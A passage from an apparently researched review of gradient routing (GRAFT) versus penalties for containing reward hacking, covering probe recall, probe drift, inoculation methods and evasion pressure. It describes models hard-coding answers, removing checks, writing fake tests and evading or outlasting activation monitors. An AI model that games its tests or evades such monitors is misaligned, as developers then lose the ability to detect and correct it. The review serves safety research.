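on average. If r is zero, it always earns more than honest work. If r is 0.1 and there are no false alarms, any penalty above 4 makes honest work the better choice. If the monitor also flags 2% of honest attempts, the penalty has to exceed 5.

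A probe gives a graded score and may catch a few examples of nearly every kind of hack, so a large penalty could sometimes work with a probe where it could not work with these rules. The model could still respond by writing versions of the hack that the probe catches less often, which would lower r and raise the penalty needed. The GRAFT experiments can't show how a probe's blind spot would change during training, because a fixed rule always classifies the same text the same way.

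Hu and colleagues say their experiments were limited to small models and simple monitors. The largest model they trained with reinforcement learning had 8 billion parameters, and in every reinforcement learning run the model wrote a single answer instead of acting over many steps. None of these runs used a language-model judge as the monitor, although the team considers such judges a plausible choice for real training and expects that they might interact differently with routing.

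## Can an internal probe do the routing?

A probe routes updates less reliably than a fixed rule because it misses some hacks, flags some honest work, and reads activations that change as the model learns.

### What a wrong flag does to each adapter

A router's recall is the share of hacks that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged outputs that are hacks. Suppose a model writes 100 coding answers, 20 of which are hacks. The table applies the catch rates and false positive rates given earlier for the general deception probe that Wong and colleagues used, with counts rounded to whole answers.

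| Threshold | Hacks flagged | Hacks missed | Other answers flagged | Precision | Share of hacks in what the retain adapter learns from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 | 17 | 1 | 75% | 18% |
| 0.48 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 56% | 12% |
| 0.29 | 18 | 2 | 32 | 36% | 4% |

Without a probe, that last share would be 20%, so the strictest threshold hardly protects the retain adapter. The loosest threshold protects it well but withholds 32 of the 80 other answers.

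Hacks that the probe misses also update the retain adapter. If recall is low, the deployed model will therefore still hack unless absorption limits how much of the hacking that adapter learns.

When the probe falsely flags a correct solution, the whole update goes to the forget adapter, which the developer later deletes. The solution keeps its full reward, so training doesn't discourage the full model from writing such solutions. But the model may come to rely on the forget adapter for legitimate work. If absorption happens with hacks, it could happen with legitimate skills too, and the retain adapter would then learn less even from correct solutions that the probe doesn't flag. The damage would be worst if the false alarms followed a pattern. For example, a probe that flags any answer in which the model writes its own tests could produce a deployed model that has never learned to test its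 code.

*HACKTRACE* trains its detector to flag attempted shortcuts whether or not they succeed, because a penalty should discourage both. With routing, however, flagging a failed hack deprives the retain adapter of a useful update. A failed hack usually earns little reward, so its advantage is negative, and without a flag it would push both adapters away from hacking.

Precision also depends on how common hacks are. If only 10 of 1,000 answers are hacks, the same probe at a threshold of 0.48 flags about 5 of them along with 95 other answers, so its precision is 5%. Early in training, when hacks are rare, the forget adapter would therefore get its flagged updates mostly from honest work, at the stage when it should be learning what a hack is. Hacks would still be about nine times as common among flagged answers as among unflagged ones. That might be enough to start separating hacks from honest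 work, but the GRAFT experiments don't test this.

### How many hacks can the router miss?

The most encouraging evidence comes from pretraining. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the Spanish afterwards. They reserved a small part of the network for Spanish and hid some of the labels, so that the unlabelled Spanish stories could update every parameter.

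They measured how much Spanish leaked into the parameters they kept. Leakage is the amount of Spanish text that ordinary training would need to reach the same skill, divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish text in the routed run:

leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens / unlabelled Spanish tokens

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled tokens but learned only as much from them as an ordinary model would from 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7%. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and was lower in larger models. Dropping the labelled stories instead has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from the unlabelled ones.

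Absorption could explain the low leakage. When Shilov and colleagues ran unlabelled Spanish through a trained model, the relative updates were much larger in the reserved parameters than in the others. But Spanish produced only slightly smaller updates in the other parameters than English did, so update size doesn't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked.

Spanish is easy to route. It differs from English in almost every word, and the labels were hidden at random, so the labelled stories resembled the unlabelled ones. The amount of Spanish was also fixed in advance. But in reinforcement learning, a model that starts to use an undetected hack produces more of it, so even a small leak could grow.

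Ward and colleagues tested lower recall in their six toy environments by flagging each detectable hack with a probability of 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.1. Hacks that the rule couldn't detect still went unflagged. In the questions about objects, where the rule could detect only a fifth of the initial hacks, a probability of 0.1 meant flagging about one in fifty. GRAFT led to less hacking than a penalty at every level of recall, and it often reduced hacking substantially even at 0.1, but it also often did worse at the intended task.

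The comparison is somewhat biased against the penalty, which stayed at 2.0 throughout. When the monitor flags only one detectable hack in ten, the average penalty is 0.2 per detectable hack, less than the 0.3 reward for a single flattering word in one of the environments. A developer who knew the recall was low could have raised the penalty, although no penalty would have applied to hacks in the monitor's blind spot.

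Recall alone doesn't determine whether routing works. In the addition task, swapping the words reduced the share of initial hacks that the rule could detect from about 81% to about 19%, and the deployed model hacked about 60% of the time. But in the questions about objects, GRAFT worked even though a rule that flagged the same three words caught only 20% of the initial hacks.

The difference probably comes from which hack becomes common during training. Ward and colleagues had adjusted the original environments so that the detectable hacks became common without intervention. After the swap, training in the addition task probably favoured a hack the rule couldn't detect, which would have left the forget adapter with few flagged examples. Similar swaps in two other environments mostly did no harm, and there the rule could still detect a substantial share of the hacks.

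A probe's recall before training can therefore be misleading. A probe used for routing has to catch a reasonable share of whichever hack training favours, and the hacks it misses have to resemble the ones it catches. The hallucination probe in Wong and colleagues' biography environment could easily fail the first requirement, because it missed most of the hacks that emerged in training.

A probe's graded score allows a more cautious design than a single threshold. Shilov and colleagues' method restricts an update only when the label is confident, and lets uncertain data update everything. With thresholds of 0.85 and 0.29, the 100 coding answers would divide as follows:

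| Probe score | Hacks | Other answers | What they would update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.85 | 3 | 1 | Forget adapter only |
| 0.29 to 0.85 | 15 | 31 | Both adapters |
| Below 0.29 | 2 | 48 | Retain adapter only |

This protects honest work from false alarms but relies on absorption to handle 15 of the 20 hacks. The two hacks in the bottom group are a bigger problem than an ordinary missed hack, because the forget adapter is off for them and can't absorb any of what the model learns from them.

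### False alarms have had less testing

The recall tests in the GRAFT paper vary only how many hacks go unflagged. In an appendix, Shilov and colleagues varied false alarms by labelling some of the English stories as Spanish, but they reported the results only as differences from a model trained without the flagged stories.

Whenever the labels missed some Spanish, routing removed more of it than dropping the flagged stories did. Routing was usually worse for English, though the gap narrowed as the labels got worse. Both methods may have deteriorated, since dropping flagged stories also loses English text when the labels are wrong, so the narrowing doesn't show that routing tolerates false alarms. The experiment also set aside 10% of the English stories as correctly labelled training data, regardless of the classifier's output. The anchor outputs play a similar role in GRAFT. A developer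 without a trustworthy anchor environment would lack that protection.

Routing can also damage related skills, even without additional false alarms. When Shilov and colleagues used it to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the model's knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment fell to the level of an ordinary model trained with 38% less computation. Leaving the biology articles out of the training data caused a drop equivalent to 7% less computation. In a coding task, ablation might similarly remove some of the model's ability to write honest tests along with its ability to write fake ones, because the two skills are closely related.

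### An attempt with steering vectors

In July 2026, a LessWrong contributor tried to route training updates with a signal from inside the model, using a smaller version of Wong and colleagues' coding environment and the same model, Qwen3-4B. The signal was a steering vector, calculated as the model's average activations on about 20 cheating solutions minus its average activations on matching clean ones. Such a vector can act as a crude linear probe, and it needs no labels for the outputs the model writes during training.

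When an internal probe did the routing, the deployed model never hacked in the test, compared with a rate of 0.323 without routing. But a vector made from texts about vampires and werewolves worked just as well, and even a random direction reduced the rate to 0.094.

This happened because the author, to save time, had inserted ready-made hacks into the early batches without inserting similar correct solutions. The router could separate the hacks simply because the model hadn't written them, so the result is weak evidence about whether the vector could recognize cheating.

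The author then tested the vectors on answers that the model had written itself, using a score that gives precision more weight than recall. With P for precision and R for recall, it is

F = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

A perfect classifier scores 1. Vectors from handwritten pairs scored at most 0.37, no better than the vampire vector's best result. Vectors from pairs the model wrote reached 0.45, and a direction fitted to the true labels reached 0.69. The author concluded that steering vectors weren't precise enough for routing, and full training runs confirmed this.

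Small differences between these scores mean little. At one of the four places in the model where the author took readings, the direction fitted to true labels scored only 0.30, below the 0.45 from the model's own pairs, so fitting to true labels doesn't give an upper limit on what a probe could do. The Wong probe in the example of 100 answers would score about 0.54 at its middle threshold and 0.41 or 0.42 at the others, but these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the score depends on how common hacks are.

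The author's last experiment had no router. Two adapters started from opposite ends of the cheating direction, in the hope that hacks would collect in one of them. The model hacked at a rate of 0.529 with both adapters on and 0.195 after the adapter meant for hacks was ablated, a reduction of about 63%. With the starting directions reversed, the deployed model still hacked at a rate of only about 0.22. In a test this small, the difference between 0.195 and 0.22 could easily be due to chance. Much of the reduction may have come from deleting half of the trained parameters, whatever they contained.

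These experiments all ran on a single graphics card, with about 32 answers per update instead of Wong and colleagues' 256. The final comparison lasted only 30 or 40 updates. It didn't include a penalty, screening or a router with accurate labels, so it can't show how routing compares with any of them. All the experiments also used LoRA adapters, which Ward and colleagues found worse at separating behaviour than added neurons.

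The results also don't rule out a properly trained probe. The *HACKTRACE* detector, which combines probes with simple features of the finished files, scored a shortcut above a clean attempt at the same problem 99.7% of the time. That required about 133,000 labelled attempts, including some 26,000 shortcuts, most of which the researchers had to elicit with special prompts. Good detection is therefore possible when a developer already has many examples of the hack. The steering vector was an attempt to work without those examples, which is harder.

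### How a router goes stale

Even an excellent probe may become less accurate as the model trains. A probe is fitted to one version of a model, and any further training can shift the activations. This can happen without any pressure to evade the probe, so leaving the probe's flag out of the reward doesn't prevent it.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two models, with about 2 and 7 billion parameters, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that should be refused. Duan then fine-tuned the models without using the probes. After fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of the probe tests and ended below 0.70 in about 14%. Compressing the models without further training did almost no damage to the probes' performance.

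A router works at one threshold, so a small fall in AUROC can hide a larger problem. Across all of Duan's model changes, the typical harmfulness probe lost 0.024 in AUROC, but its recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. Most of these probes read the prompt, while a router for reward hacking would have to read responses. In a smaller check, probes that read the response lost more.

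Duan used supervised fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning can have the same effect. According to the LessWrong review, *The Obfuscation Atlas* rewarded models for passing a visible test, and they learned to hard-code the answer. The AUROC of general deception probes on this behaviour fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. This drift also occurred without a probe penalty. An AUROC of 0.38 is worse than chance, so a router based on such a probe would tend to send honest work to the forget adapter and let hacks update both adapters.

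Routing seems particularly exposed to this problem because the full model still learns the flagged hacks. Suppose a hack scores 0.60 and its score then falls by 0.17, as in the unpenalized LessWrong runs. At 0.43, it is below the threshold of 0.48 and starts updating the retain adapter. The developer would see fewer flagged outputs and might think the model was hacking less.

### Retraining the probe

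When a probe goes stale, the information it needs is often still in the model. When Duan fitted new probes to the changed models, they typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that new probes regained high accuracy even after probes had been used to train the model. A developer could therefore refit the router every so often by running the original labelled texts through the current model.

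Refitting the probe frequently can make a large difference. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), models trained against a fixed probe soon evaded it and kept the unwanted behaviour. Refitting the probe after every model update reduced harmful answers and increased honesty. These experiments passed gradients through the probe, so a fixed probe would probably fail more slowly if it were used to route updates instead.

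The refits in that study reused the labelled texts from the first fit. This lets the probe follow changes in how the model represents those texts, but doesn't help it detect hacks unlike any of them. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, general deception probes did badly on hard-coding even when fitted after training, while a new probe fitted to examples of hard-coding detected it perfectly. A developer therefore needs labelled examples of the model's new behaviour, and the retrained probe will also miss any hack that the labeller misses.

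A developer can also repair a probe without labels by running the same ordinary texts through the old and new models, fitting a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the mapped activations. In a set of 216 tests, this repaired all 111 of Duan's probes that needed it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that probes on small models fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training, and that a similar map restored them in all nine cases.

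These successes involved general shifts in the activations. If a model has learned specifically to treat fake tests as ordinary code, a map fitted to unrelated texts may not undo that change.

Dingeto's preferred solution is to train the model so that chosen information stays readable in its activations. During training, small predictors use the activations to predict this information, and their errors are added to the model's loss. In a model with 160 million parameters, new probes could then read the chosen content reliably, with little loss of language ability. But the content was the presence of particular words, which can be labelled automatically from the text. When there were many rare targets, the predictors could also do well by always predicting "absent", until Dingeto gave rare cases more weight. Reward hacks are rare early in training and can't be labelled automatically in this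 way, so the predictors would face the same imbalance and would need another source of labels.

### Reading a frozen copy

The other option is to apply the probe to a frozen copy of the original model, which rules out drift. GRAFT makes this unusually easy, since switching off both adapters gives the original model without a second copy in memory. The toy runs already included an extra pass through the original model to measure how far training had moved the model from its starting point, but the Qwen3-8B runs did not.

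A probe on a frozen copy of the model still misses hacks that it misjudged from the start. It also can't detect what the trained model has learned unless this shows in the text. If the trained model has learned that a harmless-looking line will fool the grader, the frozen copy may represent that line as harmless. The probe then loses much of the advantage of looking inside the model and behaves more like an ordinary text classifier.

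The texts also change during training. A probe fitted to the original model's typical answers may become unreliable on answers that the original model would rarely have written, even though that model's activations for any given text stay fixed.

A developer could run the probe on both models and refit the router when their scores diverge. If the probe misses a hack in both models, comparing the scores won't reveal it, so the developer would have to independently check some unflagged outputs to find it.

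## What pressure to evade remains under routing?

Routing still lets the retain adapter learn from undetected hacks, much as a screened model does. Yet in the toy environments, screened models kept hacking in undetected ways and GRAFT models mostly didn't, so something must limit what the retain adapter learns. The amount it learns from missed hacks is roughly

number of missed hacks × size of each update × retain adapter's share of the update

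Ward and colleagues suggest how each factor might shrink. Flagged hacks may leave the model with little to gain from missed ones. The forget adapter may also make missed hacks so likely that they cause only small updates, or it may absorb most of the learning. Each explanation fits only some of the experiments.

### Less to gain from missed hacks

A hack that the probe misses has an advantage equal to its reward minus the model's average reward, so the advantage shrinks as other hacks become more common. Suppose every successful hack earns 1 and an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average. If the model never hacks, a missed hack's advantage is 0.4. If 38% of outputs are flagged hacks, the highest rate in the number game, the average rises to about 0.75 and the advantage falls to 0.25. If honest attempts also improve to 0.8, the advantage is only 0.12. With a penalty, the model would stop producing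 flagged hacks, so the average would be 0.8 and the advantage 0.2.

Ward and colleagues call this preempting exploration, because a model that has found one rewarding hack is under less pressure to find others. It works by keeping hacks that the probe misses rare in the full model. It doesn't weaken the updates from those that still occur, because GRAFT compares these hacks only with other unflagged outputs when it updates the retain adapter.

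The number game fits this explanation well, since the full model settled on flagged trivial tests and rarely tried the other hacks. But in some toy environments the full model kept writing missed hacks throughout training, yet the deployed model rarely hacked. Preemption also can't explain the experiment with agent transcripts, because 40% of the transcripts contained an unlabelled hack regardless of what the model had learned.

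The effect can also work in reverse. If the model first settles on a hack that the monitor misses, it gains little from hacks the monitor flags, as probably happened in the addition task with the swapped words. A developer who doesn't know the monitor's blind spots can't predict the direction of the effect.

### Inducing a behaviour so that the model doesn't learn it

The idea that a forget adapter could shrink the updates from missed hacks comes from methods that deliberately induce a bad behaviour during training and then remove whatever induced it.

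| Method | What induces the behaviour | Does it keep learning during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | An instruction that requests or permits it | No |
| Preventative steering | A vector added to the activations | No |
| Inoculation adapter | An adapter trained on the behaviour beforehand | No |
| GRAFT | The forget adapter | Yes |

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, sketch a theory of why this works. In their account, training pushes the model towards some favoured level of a trait, such as flattery. If an instruction already brings the model to that level, training does not push it further. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that only instructions related to the trait have this effect.

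A simple case shows how the push depends on the type of training. Suppose a model either hacks, with probability p, or works honestly. If it learns by imitating transcripts and a share f of them are hacks, the average push towards hacking is

f − p

In the agent experiment, about 44% of the transcripts outside the labelled set were hacks. A model that hacks 5% of the time would get a push of 0.39. An adapter that raised the model's hacking rate to 40% would cut the push to 0.04. One that raised it to 90% would make the push −0.46, and training would shift the remaining parameters toward less hacking.

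In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own examples, so a more likely hack also appears more often. If a hack earns d more than honest work, the average push is

p(1 − p)d

The push is about 0.01d when the model hacks 1% of the time, 0.25d at 50%, and 0.01d again at 99%. Raising the hacking rate from 1% to 50% would make the push about 25 times as strong, or about five times as strong after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In reinforcement learning, inoculation against a missed hack should work well only once the model uses that hack almost every time. The push also never reverses there, though it can with transcripts.

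This fits a known drawback of inoculation prompting, which can shift a model's exploration towards the unwanted strategy. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists this drawback alongside a more encouraging result from production training, where the prompt reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90%. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that develops after training on a narrow fault. The result shows that a prompt can limit how far the effects of hacking spread, but not that it stops the hacking.

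### Does a smaller push explain the protection?

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz et al., 2026) tested this explanation by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious advice. Without protection, the trained model's answers scored 91.7 out of 100 for "evil". Inoculation prompts reduced this to 31.6 and preventative steering to 33.3, but the two methods changed the training signal in different ways.

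The loss measures how badly a model predicts the training text. Before training, the loss on the malicious answers was 3.70. The prompts lowered it to 3.36 by making the answers less surprising, as the theory predicts. Steering raised it to 3.97 but still protected the model.

The direction of the gradient may explain the result for steering. The team scored whether training would push the activations towards the trait's direction (positive) or away from it (negative). The score was 0.012 without protection, 0.002 with the prompts and −0.021 with steering. The steering vector supplied more of the trait than the data required, so training pushed the activations away from it, much as in the simple case.

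This difference matters for models that already have the trait. Grant and colleagues trained a model to be malicious, then trained it further on the same kind of data. Steering lowered its score by 61 points compared with unprotected training, while the prompts lowered it by less than one point. A single fixed prompt worked somewhat better in related tests.

GRAFT's transcript experiment may have involved a mild version of the same reversal. Half the transcripts were hacks, so training on all of them pushes the full model towards a hacking rate of 50%. The retain adapter learns only from the transcripts outside the labelled set, where the rate is 44%. Once the full model hacks more than 44% of the time, these transcripts push the retain adapter slightly away from hacking. This could help explain why GRAFT also removed the model's existing tendency to hack on request. Nobody has tested this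 explanation, and it considers only the choice of whether to hack, while a real model makes many others.

Grant and colleagues concluded that neither the loss nor the gradient gives a complete explanation. When they removed the part of the gradient that lay along the trait's direction, steering protected the model less well, and its "evil" score rose from 23.6 to 43.2. With inoculation prompting, the score stayed at about 1. These runs were shorter than the main ones.

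### Adapters as the inducement

Inoculation adapters are the most similar method to GRAFT. Riché and colleagues first train an adapter on examples of the unwanted trait. They then freeze it, train a second adapter on data that shows both a wanted and an unwanted trait, and discard the first adapter, keeping only the second.

One test trained a model on harmful advice about extreme sports, translated into French, to teach it to answer in French without making it broadly malicious. The inoculation adapter had learned malice from ordinary chat conversations unrelated to this task, but it still suppressed the trait more strongly than inoculation prompting did. Across six setups, adapters trained on unrelated text worked about as well as adapters trained on text that closely matched the task.

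That is encouraging for routing, because the forget adapter has to protect against missed hacks after learning mostly from flagged ones. But the inoculation adapter's text still showed the same trait in a different setting. A missed hack may be a different kind of hack from a flagged one, as removing a check is different from writing a trivial test.

Control experiments suggest that the adapter must contain the right behaviour. A random adapter of the same size gave no protection, and an adapter trained on an unrelated trait gave much less than one trained on the right behaviour. Deleting parameters after training is not enough, as was also the case in the GRAFT runs without routing.

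An adapter can also induce behaviour that no instruction can. Riché and colleagues trained a model on French text written in a letter-shifting cipher that it couldn't initially use. The inoculation prompt didn't stop the model from learning the cipher, while the adapters let it learn French without reliably learning the cipher. A forget adapter could help with hacks that a model discovers only during training, if the probe flags enough of them.

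Deleting an adapter seems to leave fewer hidden triggers than removing an inoculation prompt. After inoculation prompting, the unwanted trait could return when harmless prompts resembled the original one, even if they told the model not to be malicious. Riché and colleagues found no new triggers of this kind with their basic adapter, but it preserved less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. A version that preserved more of the wanted trait had several such triggers. Across all nine setups, the results were too uncertain to show how much better the adapters were overall.

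### Absorption

As a missed hack becomes more likely, the whole update shrinks, but absorption would change each adapter's share of it. If the forget adapter already has features useful for hacking, such as a way of recognizing a weak test, a missed hack may strengthen those features instead of creating new ones in the retain adapter.

Roland and colleagues provide striking evidence, although they were studying access control. They trained a 26-million-parameter model on children's stories, with a separate removable module for each of four story topics. The shared part of the model also learned from 30% of the batches on these topics. After they switched off one topic's module, the model knew about as much about that topic as an ordinary model would after 61% of its training. For a model that had never seen the topic, the figure was 65%. Training the shared parameters directly on the topic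 had therefore added almost no knowledge that remained once the module was off.

The finding also held for more realistic topics. In an 800-million-parameter model with modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity, the shared parameters learned from half of the batches on those subjects. Removing a module still worked about as well as leaving its subject out of the training data. But the module was always on when the shared parameters learned about its subject, so it could have protected them by making the text more predictable as well as by absorbing the learning. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

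Other evidence suggests that routing removes the knowledge rather than hiding it. Shilov and colleagues used routing to remove a model's biology knowledge, then taught it biology again, which took 350 training steps. Teaching a model trained without the biology articles took 325 steps, and teaching one that had lost its biology knowledge through a common method applied after training took only 50.

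The direct evidence for absorption is weaker. Shilov and colleagues measured the updates from Spanish text on a model trained with perfect labels, so their results show what happens once the model has separated the two languages, not whether it separates them when labels are missing. Ward and colleagues didn't find the same strong split between the adapters in their toy runs. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of updates matters as well as their size. If so, measuring only gradient sizes could miss absorption.

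A frozen adapter is a better test because it can make hacks likely but can't learn anything new. In the transcript experiment, Ward and colleagues trained a forget adapter on only the labelled hacks, froze it, and then trained the retain adapter on the other transcripts. GRAFT did better than this frozen setup, which suggests that inoculation by a fixed adapter isn't enough. But GRAFT's forget adapter also learned from the unlabelled hacks, so it may simply have become better at inducing them. Each method had only one training run.

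Absorption isn't needed to explain the result in the number game, where missed hacks were too rare for the model to learn much from them. Absorption also can't explain why a deployed model hacks less than it did before training, because it only limits new learning.

Even strong absorption would leave some pressure to evade. In the number game, about 2.4% of the starting model's outputs removed checks or substituted problems, or roughly 25 in a batch of 1,024. Shilov and colleagues measured leakage of up to 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. If 2% of the effect of those 25 outputs leaked into the retain adapter, it would learn as much from each batch as from half an ordinary hack, or 50 hacks after 100 batches. Honest practice might outweigh them, but the leak would grow if missed hacks became more common in the full model.

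### Ways for the flag to return to the reward

The penalty on flagged anchor outputs in the toy runs is one such way. The forget adapter is off during these outputs, so it can't make a missed hack more predictable or absorb what the model learns from it. A missed hack in an anchor output therefore updates the retain adapter at full strength. The toy models avoided trouble probably because they rarely wrote such hacks with the forget adapter off.

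Dropping the penalty from a flawed anchor task could be worse, because the deployed configuration would then earn reward for all its hacks, write more of them and learn from those too. This loop doesn't arise in the experiment with fixed transcripts, so Ward and colleagues could use a random 1% of the unlabelled transcripts as anchors there, even though many contained hacks.

A developer could leave out the anchors. This made no significant difference in the number game, but in two of the six toy environments it reduced performance on the intended task to almost zero, and in another the model ended up worse than before training. Ward and colleagues suggest using easier tasks that people can check for flaws. The retain adapter would then be trained on honest behavior without a probe's flag entering its reward, but that training would have to carry over to harder tasks.

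Unequal adapters can also bring back a penalty, because the doubled weight for flagged hacks is correct only when both adapters have gradients of the same size. With G_R and G_F again as the squared gradient lengths in the retain and forget adapters, the correct weight is

1 + G_R / G_F

Suppose G_R is 3 and G_F is 1. A missed hack then gains 3 + 1 = 4 units of log-probability, and a flagged hack with the same reward gains 2. The full model would learn the missed hack twice as fast, and the correct weight would be 4.

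The problem would be much larger if a developer trained the whole model instead of two small adapters. In Qwen3-8B, each adapter is about 0.35% of the model's size. Under the crude assumption that squared gradient length grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a forget adapter of that size would need a weight of nearly 300. Such large updates could make training unstable, while a smaller weight would penalize flagged hacks.

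The forget adapter's capacity also matters. If it is too small to learn a complicated hack, the flagged version will be harder to learn, whatever weight the developer chooses. The model may then do better with a hack that the probe misses, because that hack can use both adapters.

### Keeping only the runs with few alarms

Developers can also create evasion pressure after training by discarding models that set off too many alarms. An example from the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, shows why this pressure is usually weaker than the pressure from training against the alarms. Suppose 10% of the models a laboratory trains are aligned, meaning they have the goals their developers intended, and a test correctly classifies both aligned and misaligned models 90% of the time.

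| | Trained | Pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned models | 100 | 90 |
| Misaligned models | 900 | 90 |

Half of the models that pass are aligned, so passing the test raises the chance that a model is aligned from 10% to 50%. The laboratory would have to train between five and six models, on average, to get one that passes.

Now suppose the laboratory penalizes models that fail the test during training, and any misaligned model can pass after a small change to its parameters. Training will probably produce that change. Nearly all models then pass, so the chance that a passing model is aligned falls back to about 10%.

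Selection creates less pressure to evade the probe than a penalty does, because it doesn't change the models. It can pick a misaligned model that passes by luck, but it can't turn a failing model into a passing one. It also uses much less information, since a laboratory that selects gets one verdict per finished model, while a penalty in a run like Wong and colleagues' would apply about 102,000 verdicts and adjust the parameters after each batch.

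The author of the example concluded that developers should use such tests to check models and never to train them. Critics replied that the calculation treats every model as an independent draw, while real training runs share data, methods and mistakes. Suppose instead that the laboratory has one recipe, with a 10% chance of producing only aligned models and a 90% chance of producing only misaligned ones. The first two models fail and the third passes. The probability of this sequence is

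aligned recipe: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0009

misaligned recipe: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0729

The third model therefore has only about a 1% chance of being aligned. The two failures were evidence against the recipe, and a lab that keeps retrying until a model passes is ignoring that evidence.

The critics also disputed that training on a test is always worse. In terms of odds, the chance that a passing model is aligned depends on two things:

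odds after passing = odds before the test × (aligned pass rate / misaligned pass rate)

Training on the test usually makes the ratio of pass rates worse, but it may also produce more aligned models. If it raised their share from 10% to 60% and made the test useless, a passing model would have a 60% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% from selection. This depends on whether good behaviour is easier to learn than passing the test dishonestly. The critics thought the best use of a good test was to identify failing training methods and abandon them. This is safer than retrying a bad method, but a developer who keeps changing the method until the test stops flagging models is gradually training against the test by hand.

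Routing makes this kind of selection harder to interpret. During a routed run, the alarms come from the full model, which is free to learn flagged hacks. Few alarms may mean that the model works honestly, or that it has learned hacks the probe misses, leaving the forget adapter little to train on. A developer who keeps only the runs with few alarms could therefore favour those in which routing has failed.

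Judging the deployed model by how often the probe flags it avoids that confusion but still favours hacks the probe misses, as Ward and colleagues' model-selection exercise showed. They also introduced a little of this selection themselves by choosing GRAFT's learning rate partly on its rate of flagged hacks. Choosing among a few learning rates adds far less pressure than penalizing every flagged output, but the pressure grows with the number of settings and runs a developer tries.

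### Models that know about routing

Ward and colleagues do not test whether a model that understood the routing scheme could influence where its behaviour is stored, and neither do the earlier routing studies they build on. The closest result is from Cloud and colleagues' grid world, where routing worked even though the agent could see which squares had labels. That agent could learn to behave differently on labelled squares, but it had only about 273,000 parameters and no knowledge beyond its grid, so it could not understand how its training worked.

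## When is a penalty the better choice?

A penalty reduces the reward for hacking, so the model spends more of its training on honest attempts. Routing leaves that reward unchanged, and a model that hacks most of the time gets little practice at the real task. For some tasks, this lack of practice may be a bigger problem than the risk of evasion.

### What routing costs

In GRAFT, the retain adapter learns nothing from a group with fewer than two unflagged answers, because a lone unflagged answer has an advantage of zero. If flags fall at random across groups of 16, almost every group has at least two unflagged answers when the monitor flags 38% of outputs, the highest rate in the number game. When it flags 95%, only about 19% of groups have at least two, and when it flags 99%, only about 1% do.

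Ward and colleagues found a related failure in a harder version of their sorting task. In the original version, a formatting instruction marks the prompts on which hacking gets no reward. They replaced it with a subtle cue, the position of the largest number, which the small model didn't detect. The model copied the unsorted list on both kinds of prompt, so training had no sorted lists to reinforce. A penalty led to slightly better sorting because it changed which answers the model wrote. Removing all reward for hacking would fix the problem, but that requires a much better monitor.

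Ablation can also remove useful skill, because unflagged honest work updates both adapters and some of what the model learns from it can end up in the forget adapter. This loss is clearest in the four unfamiliar coding formats where ablation had almost no hacking to remove but still lowered task performance by 3 to 7 percentage points. On prompts closer to the training format, performance rose slightly after ablation, from 67.0% to 68.9% on HumanEval and from 27.2% to 31.3% on LeetCode.

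GRAFT did not consistently outperform a penalty. The penalized model scored 70.7% on HumanEval, with a standard error of 7.8 points, so its score is not detectably different from GRAFT's. On LeetCode it scored 25.5%, below GRAFT. But penalties often did better at the intended task in the toy environments, and performance on two of those tasks collapsed under routing without anchor outputs. A developer who can't find a trustworthy anchor task has more reason to consider a penalty.

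### Rewards from a frozen copy

Some groups have trained on probe scores without ruining the probe. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight model with 12 billion parameters, to correct its own factual errors. Two probes find claims in the model's text and estimate which are false. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each suspicious claim, and two further probes score the retractions and corrections. The reward is

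probe score × legibility × relevance

where the original model grades legibility and relevance from the text. This rewards good corrections instead of penalizing flagged outputs, but fooling the probe would pay in the same way.

The reward probes run on a frozen copy of the original model, so training doesn't reward the trained model for disguising its own activations, but it can still learn to evade the probes by changing what it writes. Its activations can also drift as a side effect of training, which matters if the developer later uses the probes on the trained model.

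False claims fell by 58% with the full pipeline, which inserts corrections while the model is still writing and picks the best of 32 candidates for each. Of every 100 false claims by the original model, training alone prevented about 10. The inserted corrections kept the model from making another 35 or so, and corrections and retractions resolved a net 13 or so. Without training, the same monitoring and inserted corrections already reduced false claims by roughly 31%, so training on probe scores can account for only about half of the 58% reduction.

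After training, the corrections the reward probes picked succeeded about as often when the probes read the trained model as when they read the frozen copy. But this test used one seed and only required the probes to rank candidates correctly. If every score had dropped by 0.2, the ranking would be the same, but a monitor with a fixed threshold would miss more cases.

*Features as Rewards*, a summary by Goodfire, where the team works, concludes that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. The experiment can't really compare the two, because the frozen copy removed any reward for changing representations. It does provide some evidence against semantic evasion. A separate model with web search judged that more corrections succeeded as training went on, and the trained model made as many factual claims as before. But the same judge had supplied the probes' training labels,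 so its evaluation would miss any mistakes it shared with the probes. Prasad and colleagues accept that more training might change the result.

They also had a financial reason to take the risk. They estimate that using the fact-checking model as the reward for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with $3,800 for the probes.

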